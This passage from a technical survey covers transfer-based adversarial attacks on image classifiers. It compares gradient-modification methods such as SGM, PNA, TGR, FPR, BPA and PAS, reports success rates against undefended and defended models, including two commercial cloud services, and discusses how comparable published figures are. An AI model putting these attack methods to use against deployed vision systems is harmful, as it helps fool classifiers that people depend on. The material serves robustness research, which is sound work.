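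SGM also improves stronger attacks. It raised SIA's success on Inception-v4 from 38.25% to 74.26% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and on TNT-S from 68.39% to 78.14% with ViT-B. SGM helped on MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with further feed-forward layers, and on P-DARTS, a network designed by automatic search. On P-DARTS, Wang, Mo and colleagues applied the decay at every ReLU, and one attack's success on VGG-19 rose from 22.64% to 31.94%. They also reported better transfer with SGM on language models.

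### Dropping the gradient through attention

SGM shrinks everything that passes through the attention module, but the module's output Z = AV depends on the image in two ways. By the product rule, a small change in the image alters it by

dZ = A · dV + dA · V.

The first term comes from changes in the values, and the second from changes in the attention weights A. In Pay No Attention (PNA), Wei and colleagues drop the second term by treating A as a constant in the backward pass.

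For example, suppose an output averages the values 2 and −1 with attention weights 0.7 and 0.3. Raising a pixel by a small amount s changes the values by −0.5s and 0.2s, and moves 0.2s of weight from the second value to the first. The changes in the values contribute 0.7 · (−0.5) + 0.3 · 0.2 = −0.29 to the derivative, and the changes in the weights contribute 0.2 · 2 − 0.2 · (−1) = 0.6. The exact derivative is therefore 0.31, but PNA leaves out the weights' contribution and gives −0.29, so it changes the pixel in the opposite direction.

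Wei and colleagues divided ViT-B's 12 attention modules into three groups of four and tested all eight combinations of keeping or dropping the attention gradient in each group. They used 2,000 images with ε = 16 and ten steps. The attack succeeded least often on other networks when the gradient passed through all the attention maps, and most often when it passed through none. They report that the success rate rose from 29.92% to 42.47%, although the starting rate in their ablation table is 26.97%. On normally trained convolutional networks, the average success rate rose from 10.63% to 18.75%.

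The full attack combines PNA with two changes outside the backward pass. PatchOut perturbs only 130 randomly chosen patches at each step, and an extra loss term rewards larger perturbations. PNA is the strongest single component, but the other two together raised the average success rate on transformers from 26.97% to 48.82% without it. Adding PNA brought the rate to 59.15%.

Wei and colleagues argue that attention is highly specific to each network, and that ignoring its gradient stops the perturbation from relying on complex interactions between patches. The eight combinations show that dropping this gradient helps, but they don't test either explanation.

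They also report that adding the full attack to SGM raises the average on transformers from 52.28% to 63.48%. The table lists ViT-B as the only surrogate, but the 52.28% matches SGM's average over four surrogates in the main results. The comparison may therefore mix two set-ups, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Evening out the token gradients

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Token Gradient Regularization (TGR). TGR removes extreme gradient values wherever they occur, whereas PNA removes one kind of gradient completely and leaves the rest exact. Zhang, Huang and colleagues believe that a few tokens with extreme gradients tie the perturbation to features specific to the surrogate.

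TGR changes the gradient at three parts of every block: the attention map, the layer that computes queries, keys and values, and the MLP. It first multiplies the gradient by 0.25 at the attention map and the MLP, and by 0.75 at the query-key-value layer. It then sets the highest and lowest token gradients in each channel to zero. On the attention map, it zeroes the gradients in the whole row and column of each extreme entry. Zhang and colleagues refer to the lowest "magnitude", but they probably mean the most negative gradients, because zeroing values already close to zero would do almost nothing.

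Suppose the gradients of five tokens in one MLP channel are 0.2, −0.1, 3.0, 0.1 and −2.0. TGR sets the two large values to zero and divides the others by four, which gives 0.05, −0.025, 0, 0.025 and 0. The gradient that arrives through the MLP's skip connection then counts for more.

TGR multiplies the MLP's gradient by 0.25, which has the same effect as SGM's decay. It multiplies the gradient that reaches the tokens through the values by 0.75, and the gradient through the attention map by both 0.75 and 0.25, or about 0.19. TGR thus contains a milder form of PNA. Removing extreme tokens also helps, since transfer improved when TGR removed one at each end instead of none, but transfer declined once TGR removed more than three at each end.

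Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 images, using ε = 16, ten steps and momentum in every attack. The percentages below are averages of the individual success rates they report, excluding the surrogate. The convolutional victims are four normally trained networks.

| Surrogate | Victims | MI | SGM | PNA | TGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Transformers | 49.9 | 58.9 | 62.8 | 69.8 |
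| ViT-B | Convolutional | 29.0 | 27.8 | 38.8 | 42.7 |
| PiT-B | Transformers | 36.7 | 61.6 | 63.9 | 78.7 |
| PiT-B | Convolutional | 32.0 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 68.0 |
| CaiT-S | Transformers | 70.1 | 81.5 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| CaiT-S | Convolutional | 43.7 | 46.4 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Visformer-S | Transformers | 42.5 | 37.3 | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Visformer-S | Convolutional | 40.8 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 62.2 |

TGR has the highest attack success rate in every comparison, by up to 15 points. VMI, which changes only the gradient with respect to the input image, sometimes comes close. With ViT-B as the surrogate, VMI averaged 41.3% on the convolutional networks and TGR averaged 42.7%, but VMI needs many extra gradient computations at each step.

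SGM did worse than MI alone on Visformer-S, which conflicts with its inventors' claim that it helps in almost every case. Zhang and colleagues may have tested a weak version of SGM. They followed the settings of Wei and colleagues, who describe decaying only the MLP's gradient when they combine SGM with their own attack. If both groups did not decay attention's gradient, they omitted the part of SGM that matters most on a transformer.

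TGR still looks stronger than SGM in tests by SGM's inventors. With ViT-B as the surrogate, the average success rate against their ten victim models was 12.0% for PGD, 15.6% for PGD with SGM, 19.2% for TGR and 21.0% for TGR with SGM.

An ablation by Zhang and colleagues supports PNA's focus on attention. With ViT-B as the surrogate, applying TGR only at the attention map raised the average attack success rate on convolutional networks from 29.0% to 38.1%, compared with 33.7% for the query-key-value layer alone and 30.0% for the MLP alone.

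They also measured the variance of the gradients inside ViT-B on 100 images. It averaged 38.7 for MI, 19.1 for VMI and 4.4 for TGR. This is weaker evidence that lower variance causes the better transfer, because TGR shrinks the gradients by design. Multiplying a gradient by 0.25 cuts its variance by a factor of 16 even if every token keeps its relative share.

TGR's idea also works outside transformers. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the feature maps of a ResNet, 75.5% of the resulting images fooled Inception-v3, compared with 66.3% for VMI.

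Later methods alter the token gradients in other ways. Gradient Normalization Scaling (GNS) normalises and rescales the milder gradients as well as handling extreme ones. Ming, Ren and colleagues proposed adaptive token tuning (ATT) in 2024, also to improve transfer from vision transformers. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) cites ATT alongside PNA, TGR and GNS.

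### Changing the forward pass instead

All these methods preserve the surrogate's prediction. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) dropped this restriction in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*. Their method, FPR, changes the surrogate's forward pass and then takes the ordinary gradient of the altered network.

Its first part, Attention Map Diversification (AMD), multiplies every attention weight by a random number and applies softmax again:

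A′ = softmax(A ⊙ M).

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and each entry of M is a random draw between 1 − d and 1 + d. For ViT-B, Ren and colleagues set d = 25, so the multipliers range from −24 to 26. They apply AMD to only five of the 12 blocks.

This changes the attention drastically. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.3 and the other 196 share the rest equally. After the second softmax, that token's weight is about 0.67 if its multiplier is 20, about 0.007 if it is 1, and nearly zero if it is −20. The tokens the surrogate attends to therefore change randomly from one step to the next.

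The second part, Momentum Token Embedding (MTE), carries over some of each module's output from the previous attack step. If Eₜ is the output at step t, the surrogate uses

Êₜ = ηÊₜ₋₁ + sEₜ,

with η = 0.3 and s = 0.8 for ViT-B. If a value is 1.0 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, MTE turns it into 0.8 and then 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.64. The reasoning is the same as for momentum in MI.

Ren and colleagues compared FPR with the backward methods on 1,000 images, again with ε = 16, ten steps and momentum. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over 12 or 13 other networks, about half of them transformers. Here, PNA includes PatchOut and the extra loss term.

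| Surrogate | MI | PNA | TGR | GNS | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 50.9 | 68.8 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| CaiT-S | 60.3 | 64.4 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 88.1 |
| PiT-T | 54.2 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 72.9 |
| DeiT-B | 72.2 | 76.4 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 90.2 |

FPR's lead over the best backward method ranges from 2.8 to 7.0 points. Some of this lead may come from tuning, since Ren and colleagues chose FPR's best settings for each surrogate but ran the other methods at their defaults. The choice of blocks matters especially. With randomly chosen blocks in ViT-B, FPR averaged 67.7% on transformers and 70.7% on convolutional networks, below both TGR and GNS, but on DeiT-B random blocks did about as well as TGR.

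FPR also did better than TGR against two commercial services, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun, whose networks the attackers couldn't inspect. It fooled Baidu Cloud with 86% of images and Aliyun with 80%, while TGR fooled each with 78%. The test used only 50 images, so FPR led by four images on Baidu Cloud and one on Aliyun.

### Whether the backward pass is the right place

Changing the forward pass also changes the gradient, so FPR's results don't show that the backward pass is unimportant. For example, MTE multiplies each module's current output by s. If it does this before the skip connection adds the module's input, and past outputs are treated as constants, each module's derivative is also multiplied by s. With s = 0.8, MTE then includes the gradient scaling of SGM with γ = 0.8.

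AMD amplifies some gradients and suppresses others, so its effect is harder to predict. Ren and colleagues argue that large multipliers push the new weights towards 0 or 1, where the derivative of softmax, A′(1 − A′), is close to zero. Little gradient would then pass through the attention map, as in PNA. But the chain rule also multiplies this derivative by the corresponding entry of M. For the token whose multiplier was 20, the product is 0.67 · 0.33 · 20, or about 4.4.

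The AMD paper's measurements suggest that making gradients vanish isn't the main source of the benefit. When every method used the same five blocks, AMD left far more gradient at the attention maps than PNA or TGR did, yet it succeeded 80.3% of the time, compared with 60.6% for PNA and 63.2% for TGR. This gap exaggerates AMD's advantage, because the five blocks were the best ones for AMD, and restricting TGR to them lowered its success rate by about 12 to 16 points.

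Randomness probably explains much of AMD's success. A surrogate that attends to different tokens at each step acts like a series of related networks, as ghost networks do. Random decay factors were also the most valuable part of LLTA. But MTE uses no randomness, and with ViT-B as the surrogate, it averaged 78.4% on transformers and 79.6% on convolutional networks by itself, slightly better than TGR on both.

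A stop-gradient could separate AMD's effect on the forward pass from its effect on the backward pass. One version of the attack would use the ordinary attention map in the forward pass and AMD's derivative in the backward pass, and another would do the reverse. Until someone compares them, FPR is best read as evidence that good transfer doesn't require an exact forward pass. AMD does hurt transfer when it disturbs too much of the network. When it was applied to all 12 blocks of ViT-B, the attack's success rate was only 34.1% against transformers and 47.0% against convolutional networks.

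### Transfer between transformers and convolutional networks

Plain attacks transfer poorly between convolutional networks and transformers in either direction. In tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues, PGD examples made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-201 43.20% of the time but ConViT-B only 2.78% of the time. PGD examples made on ViT-B fooled TNT-S 25.99% of the time and DenseNet-201 10.04% of the time.

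Better attacks narrow the gap considerably. AITL, which selects image transformations to suit each image, fooled ConViT-B 39.18% of the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and adding SGM raised this to 52.16%. On TNT-S, adding SGM raised the rate from 73.78% to 84.66%. PAS fooled ViT about 50% of the time using only convolutional networks as surrogates. In the other direction, TGR fooled convolutional networks an average of 68.0% of the time with PiT-B as the surrogate.

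Transfer can depend more on the particular surrogate than on whether it is a transformer. With ViT-B as the surrogate, TGR fooled the same four convolutional networks only 42.7% of the time, about 25 points less than with PiT-B. PiT-B uses pooling to shrink its token grid in deeper layers, much as convolutional networks shrink their feature maps, which may make its gradients more like theirs. Adversarial examples made on Visformer-S, a hybrid of the two designs, transferred almost equally well to transformers and convolutional networks.

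With PiT-T, a smaller network of the same family as PiT-B, as the surrogate, convolutional victims were easier to fool than transformers. MI's attack success rate averaged 62.6% on the six convolutional networks that Ren and colleagues tested and 47.1% on the seven transformers. The convolutional victims include small networks such as ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3, which are probably easier to fool from any surrogate, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that PiT-T's gradients suit convolutional networks better. Ren and colleagues also describe the images as a random selection and don't mention removing those that a victim already misclassified, so the weaker networks may have misclassified more of them before the attack.

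The transformer surrogates in all these experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and were trained on labelled photographs. The results are therefore less certain to apply to newer transformers, particularly those trained on images paired with text.

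## Results against defended models (2018–2026)

The victim models discussed so far had no defences. Most of the same papers also report results on defended models, where success rates are usually lower and the attacks rank differently. How far these results apply to defences in general depends on which defences the experimenters chose.

### What each defence does to a perturbation

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label to adversarial examples. In the version that Mądry and colleagues proposed, the network attacks itself with PGD throughout training, and the weights θ solve

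min over θ of E[max over δ of L_θ(x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A perturbation computed on another network can't raise the loss more than the worst perturbation within the same budget. No transfer attack can therefore succeed more often than the best possible white-box attack with that budget. This limit doesn't apply to transfer attacks with a larger budget. Adversarially trained ImageNet models are usually trained with ε = 4/255, while many transfer experiments use 16/255.

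Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues published in 2018, is designed to defend against transferred adversarial examples. The network trains on one-step examples, many of them crafted on other networks with fixed weights, and should learn to ignore the patterns that such networks produce. But the training doesn't search for the worst perturbation, so a different kind of pattern may still fool the network.

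Other defences change the image before it reaches the classifier. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and random resizing and padding (R&P) shifts the perturbation to different pixels. Purifiers are meant to remove the perturbation. HGD and NRP are both trained purifiers. HGD is a denoising network trained to restore the features a classifier would compute from the clean image. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to the image and then remove it step by step, ideally along with the perturbation.

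Coarse patterns should survive smoothing better than fine ones. If an attack changes three neighbouring pixel values by +16, −16 and +16, averaging them leaves a change of about 5. If it raises all three by 16, the full 16 remains.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p > ½, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

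σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.64 on the 0–1 scale. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a length of about 12, far outside the guarantee. The noise may still drown out a transferred perturbation, but nothing ensures it.

### Three ensemble-trained victims

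Papers on backward-pass attacks mostly report results on the same three defended models, all produced by ensemble adversarial training. Two are Inception-v3 networks, called ens3 and ens4 after the number of networks in each ensemble, and the third is an Inception-ResNet-v2.

Wu and colleagues attacked the defended models with ε = 16/255 and 20 steps, using 5,000 images that their surrogates classified correctly. Xu and colleagues also used 5,000 images and took their baselines from earlier papers. They say they adopted the baselines' settings, which implies the same budget. The table gives both sets of results in per cent. The surrogate is ResNet-152 in the first three columns of figures and DenseNet-201 in the last.

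| Attack | Inception-v3 ens3 | Inception-v3 ens4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 ens3, from DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.47 | 10.72 | 6.97 | 18.16 |
| MI | 24.20 | 22.04 | 16.10 | 31.79 |
| DI | 28.48 | 24.19 | 17.31 | 34.84 |
| SGM | 31.57 | 27.77 | 20.02 | 41.45 |
| IAA | 43.28 | 37.88 | 26.78 | 61.02 |
| TI | 45.36 | 45.81 | 38.19 | 42.76 |
| TI + SGM | 52.62 | 52.80 | 43.96 | 46.11 |
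| PAS | 59.34 | 54.46 | 44.74 | 75.08 |

The defence weakens most attacks. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SGM fooled the ordinary Inception-v3 on 57.22% of images but ens3 on only 31.57%. Some of these successes may again be images that the victim mislabelled before the attack.

PAS has the highest rates, but its lead looks larger than it is because Xu and colleagues left TI out of their comparison. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, TI was the best of the earlier methods used alone. In their DenseNet-201 results, the row labelled DI contains TI's figures for the defended models. From ResNet-152, PAS beats SGM by 24 to 28 points but beats TI with SGM by only 6.7, 1.7 and 0.8 points. PAS also used a second network, VGG-19, to guide its search. From DenseNet-201, however, it leads TI with SGM by 29 points on ens3, which is too large a gap to dismiss. Xu and colleagues didn't test PAS combined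 with TI, which may work better than either alone.

In a second series of tests, Xu and colleagues compare the structure-based attacks with each other on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition, again apparently with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They report the results in per cent.

| Attack | ens3, from ResNet-50 | ens4, from ResNet-50 | Inception-ResNet-v2, from ResNet-50 | ens3, from DenseNet-121 |
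|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.3 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 21.8 |
| SGM | 30.4 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 36.8 |
| LinBP | 34.5 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 39.3 |
| LLTA | 50.6 | 47.3 | 33.6 | 59.1 |
| PAS | 72.8 | 70.4 | 57.9 | 70.9 |

LLTA's lead over SGM and LinBP may not come from its backward pass alone, because LLTA also transforms the image at random. PAS doesn't, so its lead over LLTA is better evidence that searching for a backward pass helps. PAS leads LLTA by 22 points with ResNet-50 and by 12 with DenseNet-121.

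PAS also has less of an advantage over strong attacks of other kinds. Xu and colleagues compared it with Admix, which mixes in small portions of other images, after combining both attacks with MI and DI. With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, PAS fooled ens3 with 71.5% of images and Admix with 62.4%, but Admix did better on ens4, with 69.3% against 66.8%. These figures contradict their claim of a consistent improvement of at least 11.5%.

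Their ablation suggests that combining skip paths matters more on defended victims than on normally trained ones. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, searching only the weights of the residual modules gave an average success rate of 23.80%, barely above the 20.30% for random paths. Searching only the convolutions gave 38.33%, and the full search gave 66.63%. The full search gained 28 percentage points over the better partial search, twice its gain on normally trained victims.

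The choice of validation model had less effect. Scoring paths on the surrogate itself still gave 60.52%. Using an undefended Inception-v3 gave 63.93%, less than VGG-19 did, even though two of the three victims have the Inception-v3 architecture. Knowing a victim's architecture may therefore not help much if the attacker doesn't have a network trained the same way.

### Why blurring the gradient helps

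TI blurs the gradient at the image, whereas SGM changes how it is backpropagated through the surrogate. TI was a weak attack on undefended networks, but with ResNet-152 as the surrogate it beat SGM by 14 points on ens3. It also fooled ens3 more often than it fooled the undefended Inception-v3, at 45.36% compared with 37.97%. Wu and colleagues used twice as many steps against the defended models, which may explain part of this difference, but PGD and SGM both did much worse on those models than on undefended ones despite the extra steps.

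Wu and colleagues explain that TI makes the perturbation depend less on the image regions that the surrogate uses to tell classes apart, which helps the attack if the defended network relies on different regions. The blur also replaces fine patterns with coarser ones, which the defended network may not have learned to ignore by training on one-step examples from ordinary networks. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either would account for SGM's weaker results, because SGM reweights the surrogate's backpropagation paths but leaves fine, surrogate-specific detail in the perturbation.

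SGM and TI combine easily because SGM changes the gradient during the backward pass and TI blurs the gradient that reaches the image. If g is the gradient from SGM and W is TI's blur, the combined attack steps along sign(W ∗ g). Suppose three neighbouring components of the exact gradient are −0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their average is about −0.07. If SGM reduces the first to −0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the average becomes about +0.07, so the attack moves the middle pixel value in the opposite direction.

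With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, adding SGM to TI raised the success rate by 6 to 7 points on the three victims. When Wu and colleagues used ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together as surrogates, the gain was 9 to 13 points, and TI with SGM fooled ens3 87.65% of the time. As on normal victims, using several surrogates helped more than any single change to the backward pass.

Blurring also changes which surrogate is better. Wu and colleagues report that ResNet-152 gives more transferable examples than DenseNet-201 against defended models, the reverse of the usual order, but their figures support this only for TI and for TI with SGM. PGD, MI, DI and SGM alone did better from DenseNet-201.

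DenseNet-201's advantage may lie in fine detail that the blur removes. The results on normal victims are consistent with this, since DenseNet-201 beat ResNet-152 on Inception-v3 by more than 9 points with PGD but by only about 1 with TI. More generally, defensive training changes the victim's gradient, so an attacker who picks a surrogate by testing it on ordinary networks may pick the wrong one. The same could happen when picking an attack, because attack rankings also change on defended victims in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues.

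### BPA at half the budget

Wang, Tong and He tested BPA on defended models under the same conditions as on normal victims, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, ε = 8/255 and 5,000 images that every victim in the main comparison had classified correctly. With PGD, BPA raised the success rate from 10.24% to 22.72% on ens3, from 9.46% to 19.28% on ens4 and from 5.52% to 12.40% on Inception-ResNet-v2. On ens3, SGM reached 13.78% and LinBP 16.24%. These rates are much lower than those of PAS, but they are not directly comparable because the BPA tests used a smaller perturbation budget and filtered images.

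A better optimiser can matter as much as a better backward pass against defended models. VMI with the exact gradient fooled ens3 27.36% of the time, more than PGD with BPA. Adding BPA to VMI raised the rate to 38.76%. LinBP gave VMI only a small gain on ens3 and slightly reduced its success on the other two victims. Targeted attacks almost always failed. Even with BPA, their highest success rate on any of the three victims was 2.52%.

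In BPA's ablation, Wang, Tong and He added one change at a time to MI. Smoothing the ReLU derivative raised the average on the three defended victims from 13.3% to 17.5%, while smoothing max-pooling raised it to 18.8%. On normal victims, the ReLU change had helped far more. ResNet-50's only max-pooling layer comes right after its first convolution, so sharing the gradient among neighbouring positions there blurs it close to the image, and the result may therefore be related to TI. With PGD, the ReLU change still helped more, at 13.6% compared with 10.9% for max-pooling.

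They also tested six other defences. The table gives success rates in per cent. NIPS-r3 is the third-placed entry in the 2017 competition.

| Defence | PGD | PGD + SGM | PGD + LinBP | PGD + BPA | MI | MI + BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 9.34 | 16.80 | 16.80 | 23.96 | 16.64 | 34.30 |
| R&P | 5.00 | 7.50 | 7.68 | 12.02 | 8.04 | 17.84 |
| NIPS-r3 | 6.00 | 9.44 | 10.08 | 15.60 | 9.92 | 22.04 |
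| JPEG | 11.04 | 13.96 | 15.76 | 22.52 | 16.68 | 30.86 |
| Randomised smoothing | 8.50 | 10.50 | 10.50 | 14.00 | 13.00 | 17.50 |
| NRP | 11.96 | 12.76 | 13.14 | 14.08 | 13.32 | 15.96 |

BPA more than doubles PGD's success rate on four of the six defences but adds only about 2 percentage points on NRP. The gain on randomised smoothing, from 8.50% to 14.00%, is uncertain. Every rate in that row is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test on about 200 images, so the gain would be from 17 successes to 28. BPA helps most against HGD, perhaps because a denoiser trained on ordinary attacks is less effective against perturbations made with an altered backward pass.

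### Stronger adversarial training

A success rate of 75% on ens3 shows that learning to resist a particular set of one-step examples doesn't protect a network from other perturbations of the same size, but it doesn't show that defences fail in general. The argument about the ceiling on transfer applies only to networks that resist their own worst-case perturbations, and ensemble adversarial training doesn't search for those.

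Wang, Mo and colleagues tested SGM on three other adversarially trained networks. Fast-AT uses a form of adversarial training that takes less computation, CFA adjusts the training for each class, and RA combines training with a more robust architecture. Their standard settings were ε = 16/255, ten steps and γ = 0.6. Each pair in the table gives the success rate in per cent without and with SGM. SIA transforms the image, MFAA disturbs hidden features, and RFA changes the surrogate's parameters.

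| Attack | Fast-AT | CFA | RA | HGD | NRP | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.25 / 22.40 | 8.77 / 10.98 | 4.03 / 4.51 | 11.78 / 29.53 | 57.38 / 61.61 | 63.15 / 64.27 |
| SIA | 22.26 / 23.68 | 12.27 / 15.32 | 4.52 / 5.18 | 32.09 / 40.62 | 67.04 / 70.41 | 65.03 / 65.80 |
| MFAA | 22.46 / 25.11 | 10.23 / 14.44 | 4.74 / 5.54 | 31.54 / 36.95 | 71.96 / 75.95 | 67.42 / 68.01 |
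| RFA | 21.70 / 23.51 | 9.40 / 13.13 | 4.37 / 4.98 | 23.48 / 40.42 | 64.12 / 64.74 | 59.60 / 64.89 |

SGM helps in every pair, and Wang, Mo and colleagues conclude that it remains effective, but its gains on the adversarially trained networks are only 0.5 to 4.2 points. Changing the attack also helps little. On Fast-AT, the weakest and strongest combinations in the table are less than 4 points apart, whereas such attacks can differ by tens of points on undefended networks.

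The absolute success rates include each defence's own mistakes on clean images, because only the surrogates had to classify the images correctly. These mistakes probably explain much of the 63.15% for plain PGD on randomised smoothing, compared with 8.50% in Wang, Tong and He's test, though the budget also differs. They may also make up most of the 21.25% for Fast-AT. The increase from SGM is therefore more informative than the totals.

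The number of steps used to craft training examples can't fully explain the weakness of the three Inception networks, because Fast-AT in its usual form also trains on one-step examples. But Fast-AT starts each example from a random point and crafts it on the network being trained, so the examples change as the network learns to resist them. Whether the examples change with the network may matter more than the number of steps.

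### Transfer between defended models

All these attacks use surrogates chosen for attacking undefended models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) asked whether defended models are more vulnerable to attacks made on other defended models. They argue that a budget of 16/255 can distort an image enough to cause errors in many networks even if those networks share no weakness, so their main tests use 4/255. They attacked 500 images, aiming to include only those that every system in a comparison classified correctly before the attack.

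Adversarial examples made on a normal ResNet-50 rarely transferred to an adversarially trained one, despite the shared architecture. PGD succeeded on 0.4% of images, and six recent transfer attacks succeeded on 0.6% to 2.2%. The next table shows results when the surrogate was adversarially trained as well, using plain PGD with ten steps. Where the surrogate and victim are the same, the figure is a white-box success rate. All rates are percentages.

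| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

The transfer rate averages 5.8% over the 12 pairs of different networks. That is low, but twice the 2.8% that PGD averaged from a normal ResNet-50 to three other normal networks, even though the defended networks are much harder to fool with full (white-box) access. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the transfer rate by the victim's white-box rate, which gives 13.6/42.0, or about a third, from Swin-B to ViT-B. OPS, the strongest of the six transfer attacks on normal victims, averaged 5.9% between defended networks, hardly more than PGD.

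To explain the pattern, they mark each pixel value as +1 or −1 according to the sign of its gradient, or as 0 if the gradient is very small. These maps agree noticeably between adversarially trained networks, but hardly at all between an adversarially trained network and a normally trained one. This is what the linear approximation would predict, since transfer depends on how many signs match. It also suggests a limit for backward-pass attacks, which would have to bring a normal surrogate's gradient signs closer to those of a differently trained network by reweighting the surrogate's paths.

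The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", overstates the result for these classifiers, since about 94% of the transferred images failed to fool them. The study supports the weaker claim that a defended surrogate is the better choice against a defended victim. It didn't include SGM, LinBP, BPA or PAS. Applying these methods to an adversarially trained surrogate would show whether they get closer to the white-box rates.

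Purifiers did much worse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues placed different purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50 and crafted adversarial examples through DDIM, a diffusion purifier run with only three denoising steps. To handle the randomness, they averaged the gradient over five runs at each of 40 attack steps. They report an average success rate of 80.4%, again with ε = 4/255, or 79.5% when the classifier with no purifier is excluded. PGD on the classifier alone averaged only 16.5% on the same eight defences.

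The surrogate purifier has to be strong enough for examples to transfer. Against DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, examples crafted through a simple averaging filter succeeded on 7.4% of images, while those crafted through DDIM succeeded on 63.6%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take such failures as evidence that transfer isn't guaranteed even when the surrogate and target share a classifier.

The attacker in this experiment knows the classifier's weights and lacks only the purifier, whereas a transfer attacker usually knows far less. The 80.4% success rate shows that hiding the purifier does little to protect a classifier whose weights are known. Repeating the test with a different classifier behind each purifier would show how much of this success remains in the ordinary transfer setting.

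## How far published success rates can be compared (2022–2026)

Most of the comparisons so far come from within a single paper, because the same attack can have very different success rates in different papers. For example, four groups crafted adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and tested them on Inception-v3. Wu and colleagues did this when they introduced SGM, and Fang and colleagues when they introduced LLTA. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) retested 12 existing attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, and Wang, Ge and colleagues ran the 2026 benchmark. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

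| Source | Images | Steps | Exact gradient | SGM | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 5,000 | 10 | 22.80 | 36.71 | – |
| Fang and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 | 30.7 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | 5,000 | 40 | 12.18 | 42.50 | 55.60 |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | 1,000 | 10, with momentum | 37.4 | 45.9 | 47.5 |

Even the relative gain varies between tests. SGM's success rate is 3.5 times that of the exact gradient in Yu and colleagues' test, but 1.2 times in the 2026 benchmark, where every attack already used momentum.

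### What moves a success rate

The choice of images alone could explain some of these gaps. Wu and colleagues kept images that their eight surrogates classified correctly, but Inception-v3 wasn't one of the eight. Yu and colleagues did use it as a surrogate, so it had classified all their images correctly before the attack. Suppose a victim mislabels a fraction e of the clean images, the attack fools it on a fraction s of the rest, and the mislabelled images stay mislabelled. The reported success rate is then

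e + (1 − e)s.

With s = 12.18%, a clean error rate of 12% would give 22.7%, almost exactly Wu and colleagues' figure for PGD. A strict filter may also lower s, because images that many networks classify correctly are probably harder to attack.

Yu and colleagues also use a different denominator for their fooling rate, counting only the adversarial examples that fool the surrogate. This makes little difference for SGM or LinBP, which fooled ResNet-50 almost every time. But IR, an attack that penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, fooled ResNet-50 on only 92.84% of images. Its fooling rate of 66.34% on VGG-16 could be as low as 61.6% over all images.

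A larger perturbation budget raises every success rate, but by different amounts. In Guo and colleagues' ImageNet tests, LinBP led SGM by 14 points at ε = 0.03, 23 at 0.05 and 15 at 0.1. ILA beat TAP at the smallest budget and lost to it at the largest. The gap between methods also depends on the number of steps, since LinBP barely improved on the exact gradient in a single step.

Other settings are easier to overlook. Wu and colleagues crafted images at 224 × 224 pixels and enlarged them to 299 × 299 for the Inception victims. Enlarging an image blends neighbouring pixels, so adjacent changes of +16 and −16 can cancel out in a pixel between them. Some experimenters feed the victim unrounded pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Rounding changes a value by at most 0.5, a small part of a budget of 16, but JPEG compression may remove much more of the perturbation. Wang, Ge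 and colleagues recommend saving the images as files before testing them. They also warn that the standard ResNet weights in torchvision, a software library, have changed. The newer weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so "ResNet-50" may not mean the same surrogate in two papers.

An average success rate can include the surrogate itself. If an attack fools six other networks 40% of the time and its surrogate every time, the average over all seven is 48.6%.

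### Checking the PAS tables

The PAS preprint shows how such choices and some plain errors can affect a comparison. Xu and colleagues state that PAS averages 88.13% on normal victims with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. But the rates in their table average 84.31% on the five other convolutional networks, 86.92% with ResNet-152 included, and 81.68% with both ResNet-152 and ViT included. The leads stated in the text, 5.62 points over IAA and 20.90 over SGM, are smaller than the leads of 7.7 and 26.2 points on the five black-box convolutional victims.

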